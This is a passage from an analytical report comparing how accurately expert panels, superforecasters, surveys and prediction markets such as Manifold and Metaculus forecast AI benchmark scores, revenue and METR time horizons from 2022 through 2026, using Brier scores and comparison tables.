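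Metaculus's rank above the XPT groups is circular, because its forecasts were the standard for scoring them and the comparison could hardly have shown them beating it. The order of the two XPT groups is more reliable, because later scoring against real results confirmed it. Hypermind's last place depends heavily on one bad miss on MMLU, though it had also missed on both benchmarks the year before.

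The experts' advantage may have come partly from following the news. In the first stage of the XPT, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, although Minerva had just scored 50%. Steinhardt thinks they hadn't accounted for Minerva, which came out close to that stage's deadline, and that some of the experts probably knew of it in time. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts. At least one XPT participant cited the Hypermind crowd's 12.7% forecast as a warning against underestimating progress again, so the two sets of forecasts weren't fully independent.

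Steinhardt also changed his mind about experts, whom he considered even worse than the crowd in 2022 but better than generalists in 2023. He put the change down partly to self-selection, since experts with good forecasts may be more likely to register them. He also thought effort mattered. The expert opinions he had in mind in 2022 came from hallway conversations, while the XPT experts had to write down numbers and could earn a little money for being right.

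Some people with the most relevant knowledge stayed out. One participant in both contests skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Another reader replied that prediction markets should welcome such information. A third objected that using it would betray whoever had shared it in confidence.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites these results as evidence about which types of forecaster are best calibrated on AI, but two benchmarks are too few to establish that. The review calls the Hypermind crowd "superforecasters", as Steinhardt did in his ranking. However, Hypermind was open to anyone who signed up, and Lifland had pointed out in 2022 that people were using the word for any generalist with a good record. Under the stricter, tournament-based meaning, Hypermind is closer to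 a retail crowd with prizes, so the two open crowds finished first and last.

### Olympiad gold on Manifold and Metaculus

XPT forecasts on the olympiad question could be compared directly with Manifold's market on the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet, which was open throughout the XPT. However, public copies of Manifold's page give no dated price between June and October 2022, so we can't recover the market price for the same period from them. The nearest dated price is 40%, from around February 2022, in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

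| Forecaster | Date | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | About February 2022 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Yudkowsky | February 2022 | 16% | 0.71 |
| XPT experts | By October 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% | 0.85 |
| XPT superforecasters | By October 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 |

The missing price probably doesn't change the comparison. The XPT experts could have come closer than Manifold only if the price had fallen from 40% to below 8.6% by the time they forecast. Such a drop would have been odd after a spring and summer in which AI improved at mathematics faster than forecasters had expected. Manifold traders had heard about this progress, because one of them posted Steinhardt's article on the market page.

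It is less clear that Manifold's traders knew more than the other forecasters. Anyone who corrected the price had to lock up mana for years, so traders may have left it closer to 50% than they believed it should be. A price near 50% scores better than a confident forecast only when the outcome is surprising. If there had been no gold by 2025, Manifold's 40% would have scored 0.16, much worse than the experts' 0.007 and the superforecasters' 0.0005.

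If two forecasters state probabilities f and g for an event whose true chance is q, their average Brier scores differ by (f − q)² − (g − q)². This is zero when q is halfway between f and g, so the higher forecast is better when q is above that midpoint. A forecast of 40% was therefore better than 8.6% if the true chance of gold, seen from 2022, was above about 24%. One gold medal doesn't establish that the chance was that high. The experts' 8.6% was nearly the same as Christiano's 8%, which suggests that his number was ordinary for a well-informed person at the time.

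The Manifold and XPT questions were worded differently, but probably not enough to matter here. XPT forecasters gave a year and Manifold traders bet on yes or no, but the gold-level scores of July 2025 counted for both questions.

Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) opened in March 2021 and asks forecasters for a date. The rules exclude earlier years' problems, according to an extract in *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, so the AI must sit the latest olympiad. By 2023 at the latest, the question also required the AI to be open-source, a condition that Michael Vassar and his opponent left out of their bet. This ruled out OpenAI's and Google's models, so the question was still open in October 2025, when its 284 forecasters gave a median date of 2026.

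The Metaculus forecast from the summer of 2022 is uncertain as well. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced yearly medians, probably from this question, that put the first gold in 2029 as of July 2022. In the comments under Steinhardt's post, a mathematician was surprised at how little the Metaculus date had moved after the MATH result and wondered if too few people were forecasting.

A median of 2029 means forecasters put the chance of a gold by July 2025 below 50%, but the exact figure depends on how they spread their probability over the years. If they thought gold equally likely at each remaining contest, the chance over the next three would be 1 − 0.5^(3/7), or about 26%. They may well have expected the odds to improve over time, which would lower the figure. A forecast of 26% scores 0.55 if the July 2025 results count and 0.07 if they don't. Metaculus would rank between Manifold and Yudkowsky if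 the closed models are included, and would have the best score under its own rules.

### The other 34 questions

Experts look clearly better than superforecasters on the four AI benchmarks, but the difference disappears over all 38 resolved questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and that the gap was not statistically significant.

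Climate technology helps explain why. Experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters said $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Experts may tend to be optimistic about their own field, and AI happened to be a field where optimism made forecasts more accurate. Two climate questions are not enough to prove this, but they make the AI results weaker evidence of special knowledge.

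Individual forecasters were also less accurate than two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so cautious forecasts were usually more accurate. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change method, and no evidence that they beat the trend method.

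*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports a large survey of AI researchers, had already cited a long study of political forecasting in which experts did worse than crude extrapolation. But it also argues that technical progress can be regular enough for experts to use that regularity in forecasting. On the XPT's evidence, a reader who wants one forecast should use a group's median rather than an individual's forecast, and should ask why the median departs from the trend.

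### Why the public sample was not a betting crowd

The Institute also put questions to educated members of the public, who did far worse. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, about the gap between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. This result alone doesn't show that ordinary people can't usefully forecast AI or that markets open to them are unreliable.

People on Manifold or Polymarket choose which questions to bet on. Someone who has never heard of MMLU can ignore a market on it, whereas a survey respondent has to give an answer. Traders can also see the current price before they act, so even an uninformed person can do reasonably well by leaving the price where it is.

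The 1.82 figure also describes individuals, whereas a market price combines many people. Averaging improved the XPT participants' forecasts by about one standard deviation. If it helped the public as much, their combined forecast would still trail the typical panellist by about 0.8 standard deviations. The gain could be larger or smaller, depending on whether their errors cancel or lean the same way. So the sample is good evidence that randomly chosen amateurs forecast badly, but weak evidence about amateurs who volunteer to bet.

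### Scoring the 2016 expert survey

The four XPT benchmarks all concern language and mathematics, but an older survey covered a wider range of abilities. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would be able to do various tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* noted that many of these milestones should arrive within a decade, and that it would then be possible to check how reliable the experts were.

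For each task, the researchers named the years by which it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. "Feasible" meant that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it tried. In February 2023 an analyst judged that AI had achieved ten of 32 of the narrower tasks. The researchers' answers implied about nine, and their Brier score was 0.21.

The analyst then changed the forecasts to see if a more or less optimistic group would have done better. The score worsened to 0.26 with every date 1.5 times further away and to 0.29 with every date 1.5 times closer, so on these questions extra optimism would have hurt the experts' score more than extra pessimism. AI had moved faster than the experts expected at writing text and code, and slower at games and robotics. As of early 2023 it could not fold laundry as well as a person, assemble any LEGO set from its instructions or win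 a five-kilometre race on legs.

A score of 0.21 sounds better than it is. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would happen, and answered 31% to all of them, would have scored 0.31 × 0.69, also about 0.21. The experts had the overall pace about right, but the score alone gives little sign that they knew which tasks would come first. (Shuffling their forecasts among the tasks did make the score worse, at 0.31, so they had some idea.)

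The result was also sensitive to single judgements. The analyst at first found no convincing case of an AI writing a high-school essay that would earn high marks. A slightly later chatbot did so, and counting that chatbot would have raised the experts' score from 0.21 to 0.24. Part of that increase came from the analyst rounding down the experts' forecast. The experts had given the essay a 10% chance within two years and 50% within seven, and the analyst used 10% for the date in question, five and a half years out. A straight line between the two points gives 38%. If the essay counts, a 10% forecast scores 0.81 and a 38% forecast scores 0.38.

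Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reads the same survey more generously and counts the essay as a success for the experts. It finds that only one of the predictions they were 90% sure of failed, that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds. That may reflect a lack of interest more than a lack of ability, since no leading laboratory seems to have tried very hard. Asterisk is less impressed by a second survey, from 2022, in which researchers gave dates about five years away for several milestones that ChatGPT reached within months, and for at least one that AI had already reached. These researchers were forecasting at about the same time as the XPT participants and were too pessimistic about the same kind of system.

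Metaculus has the largest collection of settled AI questions, and its errors also go in both directions. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* gathered 259 questions and used the crowd's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life. It found weak evidence that the crowd had expected more progress than occurred. Metaculus published its own analysis after someone claimed that its score on yes-or-no AI questions, 0.207 against 0.25 for a coin flip, was near chance. It found that its forecasters did better on questions asking for a date or a quantity. As with the 2016 survey, that score is hard to judge without knowing how many of the events happened.

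### Four questions with one cause

When every event in a set happens, a forecast of f scores (1 − f)² on each, so a higher f always gives a better (lower) score. All four AI events happened, so scores on those questions rank forecasters by how optimistic they were. Someone who knew nothing about AI and forecast 90% on every question would have scored 0.01, far better than any group average among the 169 participants. Testing whether optimistic forecasters know anything requires questions on which high forecasts can score badly, such as the climate questions or the robotics tasks from 2016.

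The four outcomes were also correlated. Language models improved at mathematics, exams and reading at about the same time and for related reasons, and the systems that reached olympiad gold were language models too. Someone who underestimated these models in 2022 was likely to forecast all four questions poorly.

The experts gave the MATH result 2.3 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. The ratio was 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for the olympiad. If the four outcomes were independent, an observer who had trusted both groups equally should multiply these likelihood ratios and trust the experts about 65 times as much, which is about 6 bits of evidence. But if all four outcomes followed from the single fact that language models would improve quickly, they should count as one piece of evidence, with a ratio somewhere around 2 to 4, or 1 to 2 bits.

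Correlation between the events does less to excuse the superforecasters' own probabilities. If those four probabilities were right and the events were independent, all four would happen about 1 time in 32,000. Even with the strongest possible correlation, all four would happen at most 2.3% of the time, because that was the superforecasters' probability for the olympiad gold alone. Either they were quite unlucky or they badly underestimated AI. The same limit for the experts is 8.6%, which makes bad luck a much more plausible explanation for their results.

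The olympiad result was also close, and Epoch AI notes that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do. If the exam had been harder and no AI had reached gold in 2025, with the other three results unchanged, the experts would still have been ahead, with an average score of 0.38 against 0.58 for the superforecasters. Manifold would have fallen from first to last among the table's five forecasts on olympiad gold. Its lead over both panels depends entirely on one contest and on a price from several months before the panels forecast.

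The next large batch of XPT questions settles in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. If he does, the experts will again look far better, for much the same reason as before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls for frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Such tournaments would produce results much sooner and could include milestones that AI is likely to miss.

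## Who came closest on questions set since late 2024?

Two projects now collect forecasts of AI milestones only months away. AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, runs a yearly survey with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose staff include Eli Lifland. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament, runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Manifold and Metaculus carried some of the same questions, so the survey forecasts can be compared with those of crowds that anyone can join.

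### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The first survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, describes the respondents as fairly junior. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years of it or less. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly, for example in human extinction. Like Manifold users, the respondents chose to take part, but they staked nothing.

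The survey asked for the best score any AI would reach by the end of 2025 on five benchmarks related to AI research. It also asked about the combined annualised revenue (the latest month times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, and about public concern. Respondents could add a range they were 80% sure of.

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing it |
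|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (a strong human solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real faults in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench: tasks from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a desktop computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
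| Combined revenue of the three companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, but the revenue median was far off. The outcomes are less precise than their decimals suggest. The RE-Bench figure is the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems, and two rival models that might have done better had no score. A major update to OSWorld in July 2025 changed most of its tasks. Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld outcome as 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%, so the 86% in the last column may refer to the lower figure.

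Among the benchmarks, respondents' forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Epoch AI found two likely mistakes in the explanations a few dozen of them gave. Some called the tasks hard without extending the existing trend, and many expected companies to keep quiet about high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. The survey also gave the best score so far as 35%, when the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Adding the 27-point gain that respondents forecast to 45% would have given 72% and halved their error.

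The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, which was seven points too high. Respondents argued that companies tuned their models for this test and that scores usually rise quickly once they start climbing. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were sound and isn't sure why the scores stopped where they did. But 88% was a high forecast for a single model, since all the models Epoch AI had tested had solved only 87% of the problems between them.

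An outdated starting point explains part of the revenue error too. The survey's $4.7 billion baseline used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December the three companies' total was nearer $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the baseline. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, which removes around 40% of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

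By contrast, forecasters overestimated public concern. A few predicted that more than 5% of Americans would name technology as the top problem, because they expected alarm over jobs and AI safety. Epoch AI suspects that most people didn't think hard about this question and picked a small round number.

Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimate was 60% for a higher rating on hacking, 65% on acting autonomously, and 30% on helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. All three happened, so the average Brier score is 0.26 (lower is better), slightly worse than answering 50% each time. In May 2025 AI Digest expected to cancel the weapons question because OpenAI had rewritten its rating system, but counted it as a Yes in the final results. Without that question, the average is 0.14.

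### Who ranked highest

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her AI forecasts, came third. Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting contests, came 14th. Cotra reviewed her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, and her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was little better than the median. The ranking measures accuracy relative to the other entrants, and she came third despite large errors because most entrants had made larger ones.

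Staff of the AI Futures Project also did well. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st, according to the organisation's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. If ranks were random, three given people would all finish in the top tenth about 1 time in 1,000. But their organisation had helped to write the questions, and their colleague Lifland decided how to settle them, so he kept his own entry anonymous. The three may have done well because they are better forecasters than most or just because they knew these tests better.

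Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The second group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Forecasting high benchmark scores doesn't require expecting human-level AI soon. Epoch AI mentions Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued publicly that human-level AI is decades away. Someone with that view can still expect benchmark scores to rise quickly if he thinks they are a poor guide to what AI can do at work.

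### How one announcement changed the forecasts

OpenAI announced its o3 model in late December 2024, while the survey was open, and the best reported score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to about 24%. People who had already answered had a median forecast roughly 30 points below the eventual result of 40.7%, so around 11%, while those who answered afterwards had a median about 10 points above it, so around 51%.

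The whole group's almost perfect 40% is therefore partly an accident. It combines a forecast that was much too low with one that was too high, and it would have been different if more people had answered in December. Of the 413 ranked forecasters, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after it.

OpenAI's way of measuring the score may have misled those who answered later. The 24% came from the company's own test of o3, but Epoch AI's best measurement of the same model was about 18.7%. Epoch AI's tests decided the outcome at the end of the year, so respondents were starting from a figure several points too high.

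### The same questions on Manifold and Metaculus

Manifold opened markets that named AI Digest as their settlement source and copied the survey's rules. On 18 January 2025, two days before the survey closed, traders in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* gave an 89% chance to a score of at least 30%. They were right, but only 13 people had traded, and a range of 30 to 100% is a vague forecast.

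A second version had narrower ranges. Users could trade it for cash until Manifold shut down its cash markets, which froze the prices on 12 February 2025. The last cash prices were 6% on a score below 35%, 9% on 35 to 40%, 12% on 40 to 45%, 15% on 45 to 50%, 21% on 50 to 65%, and 38% on anything higher. The four lowest ranges add up to 42%, so the median is about two-fifths of the way through the 50 to 65% range, at around 56%. That is 15 points too high, compared with 10 for the survey respondents who had also seen o3.

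The same method gives medians for two other benchmarks. The median for Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* was about 86%, slightly closer to the outcome than the survey's 88%. The median for Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* was about 74%, much closer to the final 72.6% than the survey's 60%. If the outcome had stayed at 66.3%, the survey would have been closer by about a point.

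None of these cash markets had more than 15 traders, and the traders had at least three more weeks of news than the survey's respondents. They might have done better on OSWorld because they were good at forecasting, had seen newer results, or were lucky.

The Metaculus crowds were smaller still. By 21 December 2024, five people had forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, and their median of 79.8% was the closest of any group. In February, ten forecasters answered a version of the same question from Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025). Their median was 94.2%, and the outcome fell outside the middle half of their combined forecast, which ran from 90.5% to 96.9%. With so few people, the result depends mostly on who takes part.

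Ten forecasters had a median of 70.8% in a February copy of Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024). Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, an undated listing, gives medians of 62.3% for Cybench and $19.7 billion for revenue, each from three forecasters. The Cybench median is almost identical to AI Digest's 62%, but both groups may have started from the same outdated score, so their agreement adds little confidence.

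### More time did not always help

Manifold's play-money version of the FrontierMath market stayed open after the cash version closed. On 29 October 2025, its 113 traders put the chance of a score below 35% at 57%. The crowd's forecast had earlier been too high, but with two months left it was too low.

Some of the traders' doubt was about which scores would count, so the price was partly a guess about settlement, as with the olympiad contracts. OpenAI had reported 32% for its o3-mini model under its own test conditions, and one trader said Epoch AI's figure for the same model was less than half that. Another argued that OpenAI had used far more computing per problem, which the rules allowed within limits.

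One way to score a market with several ranges is to treat each boundary as a yes-or-no question (will the score reach 35%, 40%, and so on) and average the Brier scores. By that measure, the February prices score 0.21 and the October prices 0.18, so more than eight months of extra news hardly improved the forecast. The outcome was 40.7%, and using a single boundary would have been misleading. At 40%, the February price scores 0.02 and the October price 0.53, but at 45% they score 0.54 and 0.03.

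Forecasts improved more over time on SWE-bench Verified. Manifold traders gave the correct score range, 75 to 85%, a 24% chance in February and a 59% chance by late October. The OSWorld market also did well, with a last price of 83% on the correct range before Manifold settled it in January 2026.

Polymarket's FrontierMath contract drew more people but is less informative. Struct's *AI model scores 90 on FrontierMath benchmark in 2025* lists 365 traders and $191,000 in volume on whether any model would reach 90%. The best score was below 45%. A smaller market, Manifold's *Will any AI model score >80% on Epoch's Frontier Math Benchmark*, stood at 10% in July 2025, which was reasonable for an event that didn't happen. Neither contract is properly comparable with the survey, because its median of 40% doesn't show what chance respondents gave to scores this high.

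Forecasts for Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2 are even harder to compare. Polymarket included both in its "Nothing Ever Happens" market, where one price covered five conditions. The Harvard group's page also lists a forecast of 56.3% for the best score on Humanity's Last Exam before 2026, but there is no market price from the same weeks to compare it with.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

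LEAP puts the same questions to experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 339 experts, who include highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff of leading AI companies and policy specialists. Most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% in a year of the IARPA tournament. Participants usually give a median forecast and a range. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

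Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed in the first three rounds. Where they differed, experts tended to expect more progress, as they had in 2022. The public expected less progress. For example, the median expert forecast a FrontierMath score of 75% at the end of 2030, while the median member of the public forecast 50%.

These experts are far more cautious than AI Digest's respondents. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a FrontierMath score of about 80% for the end of that year, higher than the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030. About half of the variation in LEAP forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so some experts may have expected much faster progress than the median.

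The panel's clearest error so far was on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. In a survey from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the median forecast for 2030.

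That 33% is only five problems out of 15. A model that solves such problems 14% of the time would get at least five of 15 right about 1 time in 20. LiveCodeBench Pro's problems also change over time, so the score might be lower on a later set. But the LEAP question is about the best score on any set, so a lucky result counts, and the Institute says the answer will now be at least 33%.

One reader of the results noticed that the four leading models at the time of the survey had each solved only one of the 15 problems, but had solved three between them. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two to the total that some AI could solve. The experts' forecasts for the best single model were clearly too low, but their error would look smaller if the question were how many problems at least one model could solve.

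### Forecasts of METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. A model with an 80% time horizon of two hours succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

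In April 2026 LEAP asked for the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The best at that point was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The public's median had already fallen, and the other two groups' had more than seven months to go. (The survey stayed open until 11 May, so a few late respondents may have seen the result.)

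A rise in the 80% horizon from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between 20 April and the end of December means one doubling about every seven months. Traders on Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* were discussing a faster trend in February, and one estimated that recent doublings had taken 4.5 to 5 months. At that pace, the 80% horizon would have reached about five hours by the end of December.

The experts seem to have expected a sharp slowdown after that. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours during 2030 would mean doubling every two and a half to three years. The experts' two medians are a strange combination, but a group's medians can come from different people, so this may not be any one expert's view.

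The day before LEAP's survey opened, a closely related contract, Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon*, gave an 86% chance that METR would report an 80% horizon of at least three hours during 2026, up from 79% in a copy from late March. The Mythos result met that condition less than three weeks later, so the 86% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.02. The public's median of exactly three hours implies a chance of about 50%, which scores 0.25. Experts and superforecasters must have put the chance above 50%, but their published medians don't show how far above.

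Manifold's traders and METR's staff made similar forecasts for the 50% horizon. One trader reported an informal poll of METR staff, about half of them technical researchers. On average they gave a 68% chance that the longest horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. Manifold's prices on 1 February were 71% and 23%, but traders could read the poll in the comments under the market and may have copied it. Cotra was more optimistic than the market. Her median was 24 hours, and traders gave a 34% chance that the horizon would exceed that.

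There was some doubt about whether METR could settle these questions. The staff forecasts assumed that METR would still publish a comparable figure, and the poll put the chance of a clear settlement at only about 60%. Cotra pointed out that METR would need new, longer tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may take a while to test new models or skip some of them, so a model could be good enough for a Yes but never get a score.

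The next table pairs the panels with the open crowds. In a near-matched pair, the event, deadline, rules or date differs or is uncertain.

| Question | Panel or named group | Open crowd | Outcome | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath at least 30% in 2025 | AI Digest: above 50% (median score 40%) | Manifold, 18 January 2025: 89% | Yes | Matched |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI Digest: 88% | Metaculus, 21 December 2024: 79.8% | 80.9% | Matched |
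| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI Digest: 88% | Manifold, 12 February 2025: about 86% | 80.9% | Near-matched (later date) |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest: 40% | Manifold, 12 February 2025: about 56% | 40.7% | Near-matched (later date) |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | AI Digest: 60% | Manifold, 12 February 2025: about 74% | 72.6% | Near-matched (later date) |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | AI Digest: 60% | Metaculus, 22 February 2025: 70.8% | 72.6% | Near-matched (later date) |
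| Revenue, end of 2025 | AI Digest: $16 billion | Metaculus, undated: $19.7 billion | $30.4 billion | Near-matched (date unknown) |
| METR 80% horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP: experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | Manifold, 19 April 2026: 86% for at least 3 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 | Near-matched (length against threshold) |
| METR 50% horizon above 32 hours in 2026 | METR staff: 29% | Manifold, 1 February 2026: 23% | Runs to end of 2026 | Near-matched (staff assumed METR would publish) |
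| METR 50% horizon above 24 hours in 2026 | Cotra: 50% | Manifold, 1 February 2026: 34% | Runs to end of 2026 | Near-matched (two weeks apart) |
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, 2026 | LEAP experts: 14% | No price | At least 33% | Not comparable |
| FrontierMath at least 90% in 2025 | No probability given | Polymarket: no dated price | No | Not comparable |

The open crowds came closer in most of the settled pairs. The exception is the FrontierMath score, where the survey came closer, helped by respondents who had answered before o3. But most of these crowds had 15 people or fewer, and the panel in all but one of the settled pairs is made up of AI Digest's volunteers. The only settled comparison with recognised experts and superforecasters is the METR question, where Manifold gave a high probability to a result that both panels also thought likely.

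### Early results for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026. It covered benchmark scores, company revenue, how much AI speeds up work, and public opinion. They do not seem to have published the group's medians, so the best early evidence comes from Cotra's own forecasts for the year, which she made in mid-January.

She expected the three companies' annualised revenue to reach $110 billion in December 2026 and gave a 60% chance that it would be between $60 billion and $300 billion. That range is much wider than her benchmark ranges, which makes sense after her error the year before. Her median for the share of Americans who name technology as the top problem was 2%, the same as AI Digest's mistaken median for 2025.

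Her forecast of METR's 50% horizon was the first to look wrong. She predicted 24 hours, which was above the trend since 2019 of somewhat less than 20 hours by December. The longest horizon at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. By early March she wrote, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. Manifold's traders raised their estimates at about the same time. They gave a horizon above 20 hours a 53% chance on 1 February, and three weeks later they gave a similar claim in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* a 90% chance.

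Cotra had also chosen an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each easier task by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each harder one. If she was well calibrated, AI should manage around four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones.

She checked them on 13 August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Claude models had finished two Pokémon games, several AI systems had perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad, and AI could probably make a passable visual novel (a simple story game with choices). A coherent four-minute film looked likely by December. She found no clear case of an AI organising a child's birthday party.

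Among the harder tasks, AI was nowhere near planning a wedding for 100 guests or writing a first-rate text adventure. It had not yet matched top players at the card game Slay the Spire 2 or made a festival-quality film, though she thought the film might come before the end of the year. The remaining task was to write a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told her that the systems still couldn't explain their work well enough to write the papers. She nonetheless counted that forecast as beaten in spirit.

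That makes three of the easier tasks and arguably one of the harder ones, with four and a half months left. Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. But her probabilities may still prove accurate, since the final count will exactly match her expectation if AI completes one more of the easier tasks and no more of the harder ones. She also relied heavily on two AI models to judge the tasks, and she noted that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI.

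### Were these questions easier than the 2022 ones?

A shorter deadline helps forecasters because it leaves less time for surprises. The forecasters in 2022 looked up to three years ahead, while AI Digest's respondents looked about one year ahead and could see that reasoning models were improving quickly. But a single announcement made the early FrontierMath forecasts obsolete within weeks, and something similar happened to LEAP's forecast on hard programming problems. A year-ahead forecast made just after a jump in AI ability can be much better than one made just before it, even if the same people make both.

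Benchmarks with a maximum score also limit how wrong a forecast can be. Someone who forecast 88% on SWE-bench Verified could not have been more than 12 points too low. Revenue has no maximum, and the revenue forecasts had the largest error in the survey. The respondents' better record on benchmarks is therefore partly due to the maximum score, and it gives little reason to trust them on economic questions.

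No group's forecasts were too low every time. AI Digest's median forecast was too low on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue but too high on SWE-bench Verified and public concern. Manifold's traders guessed too high on FrontierMath in February 2025 and too low in October. Cotra overestimated most benchmarks in 2025 and underestimated time horizons in 2026. LEAP's experts guessed too low on programming, and their forecast of METR's time horizon looks likely to be too low as well.

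The superforecasters, who had been furthest off on AI in 2022, were no longer more cautious than the experts about METR's horizons, and expected an eight-hour horizon two years sooner than the experts did. Their average forecast of how much AI will be changing society in 2040 also rose by more between mid-2025 and spring 2026, by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, against 0.20 for the experts. They may have learned from their earlier errors, though LEAP's superforecasters are not necessarily the same people who took part in 2022.

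LEAP's early results are also biased towards showing forecasts that were too low. When a question is about the best score by a certain date, a forecast is proved too low as soon as a model beats it, but it can't be proved too high until the deadline. Forecasts that were too high therefore don't appear in results published before then. Cotra's August review has the same bias, because a task that an AI has already done counts as evidence that she was too cautious, while AIs still have until December to do the rest.

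## How well do markets predict model releases and leaderboards?

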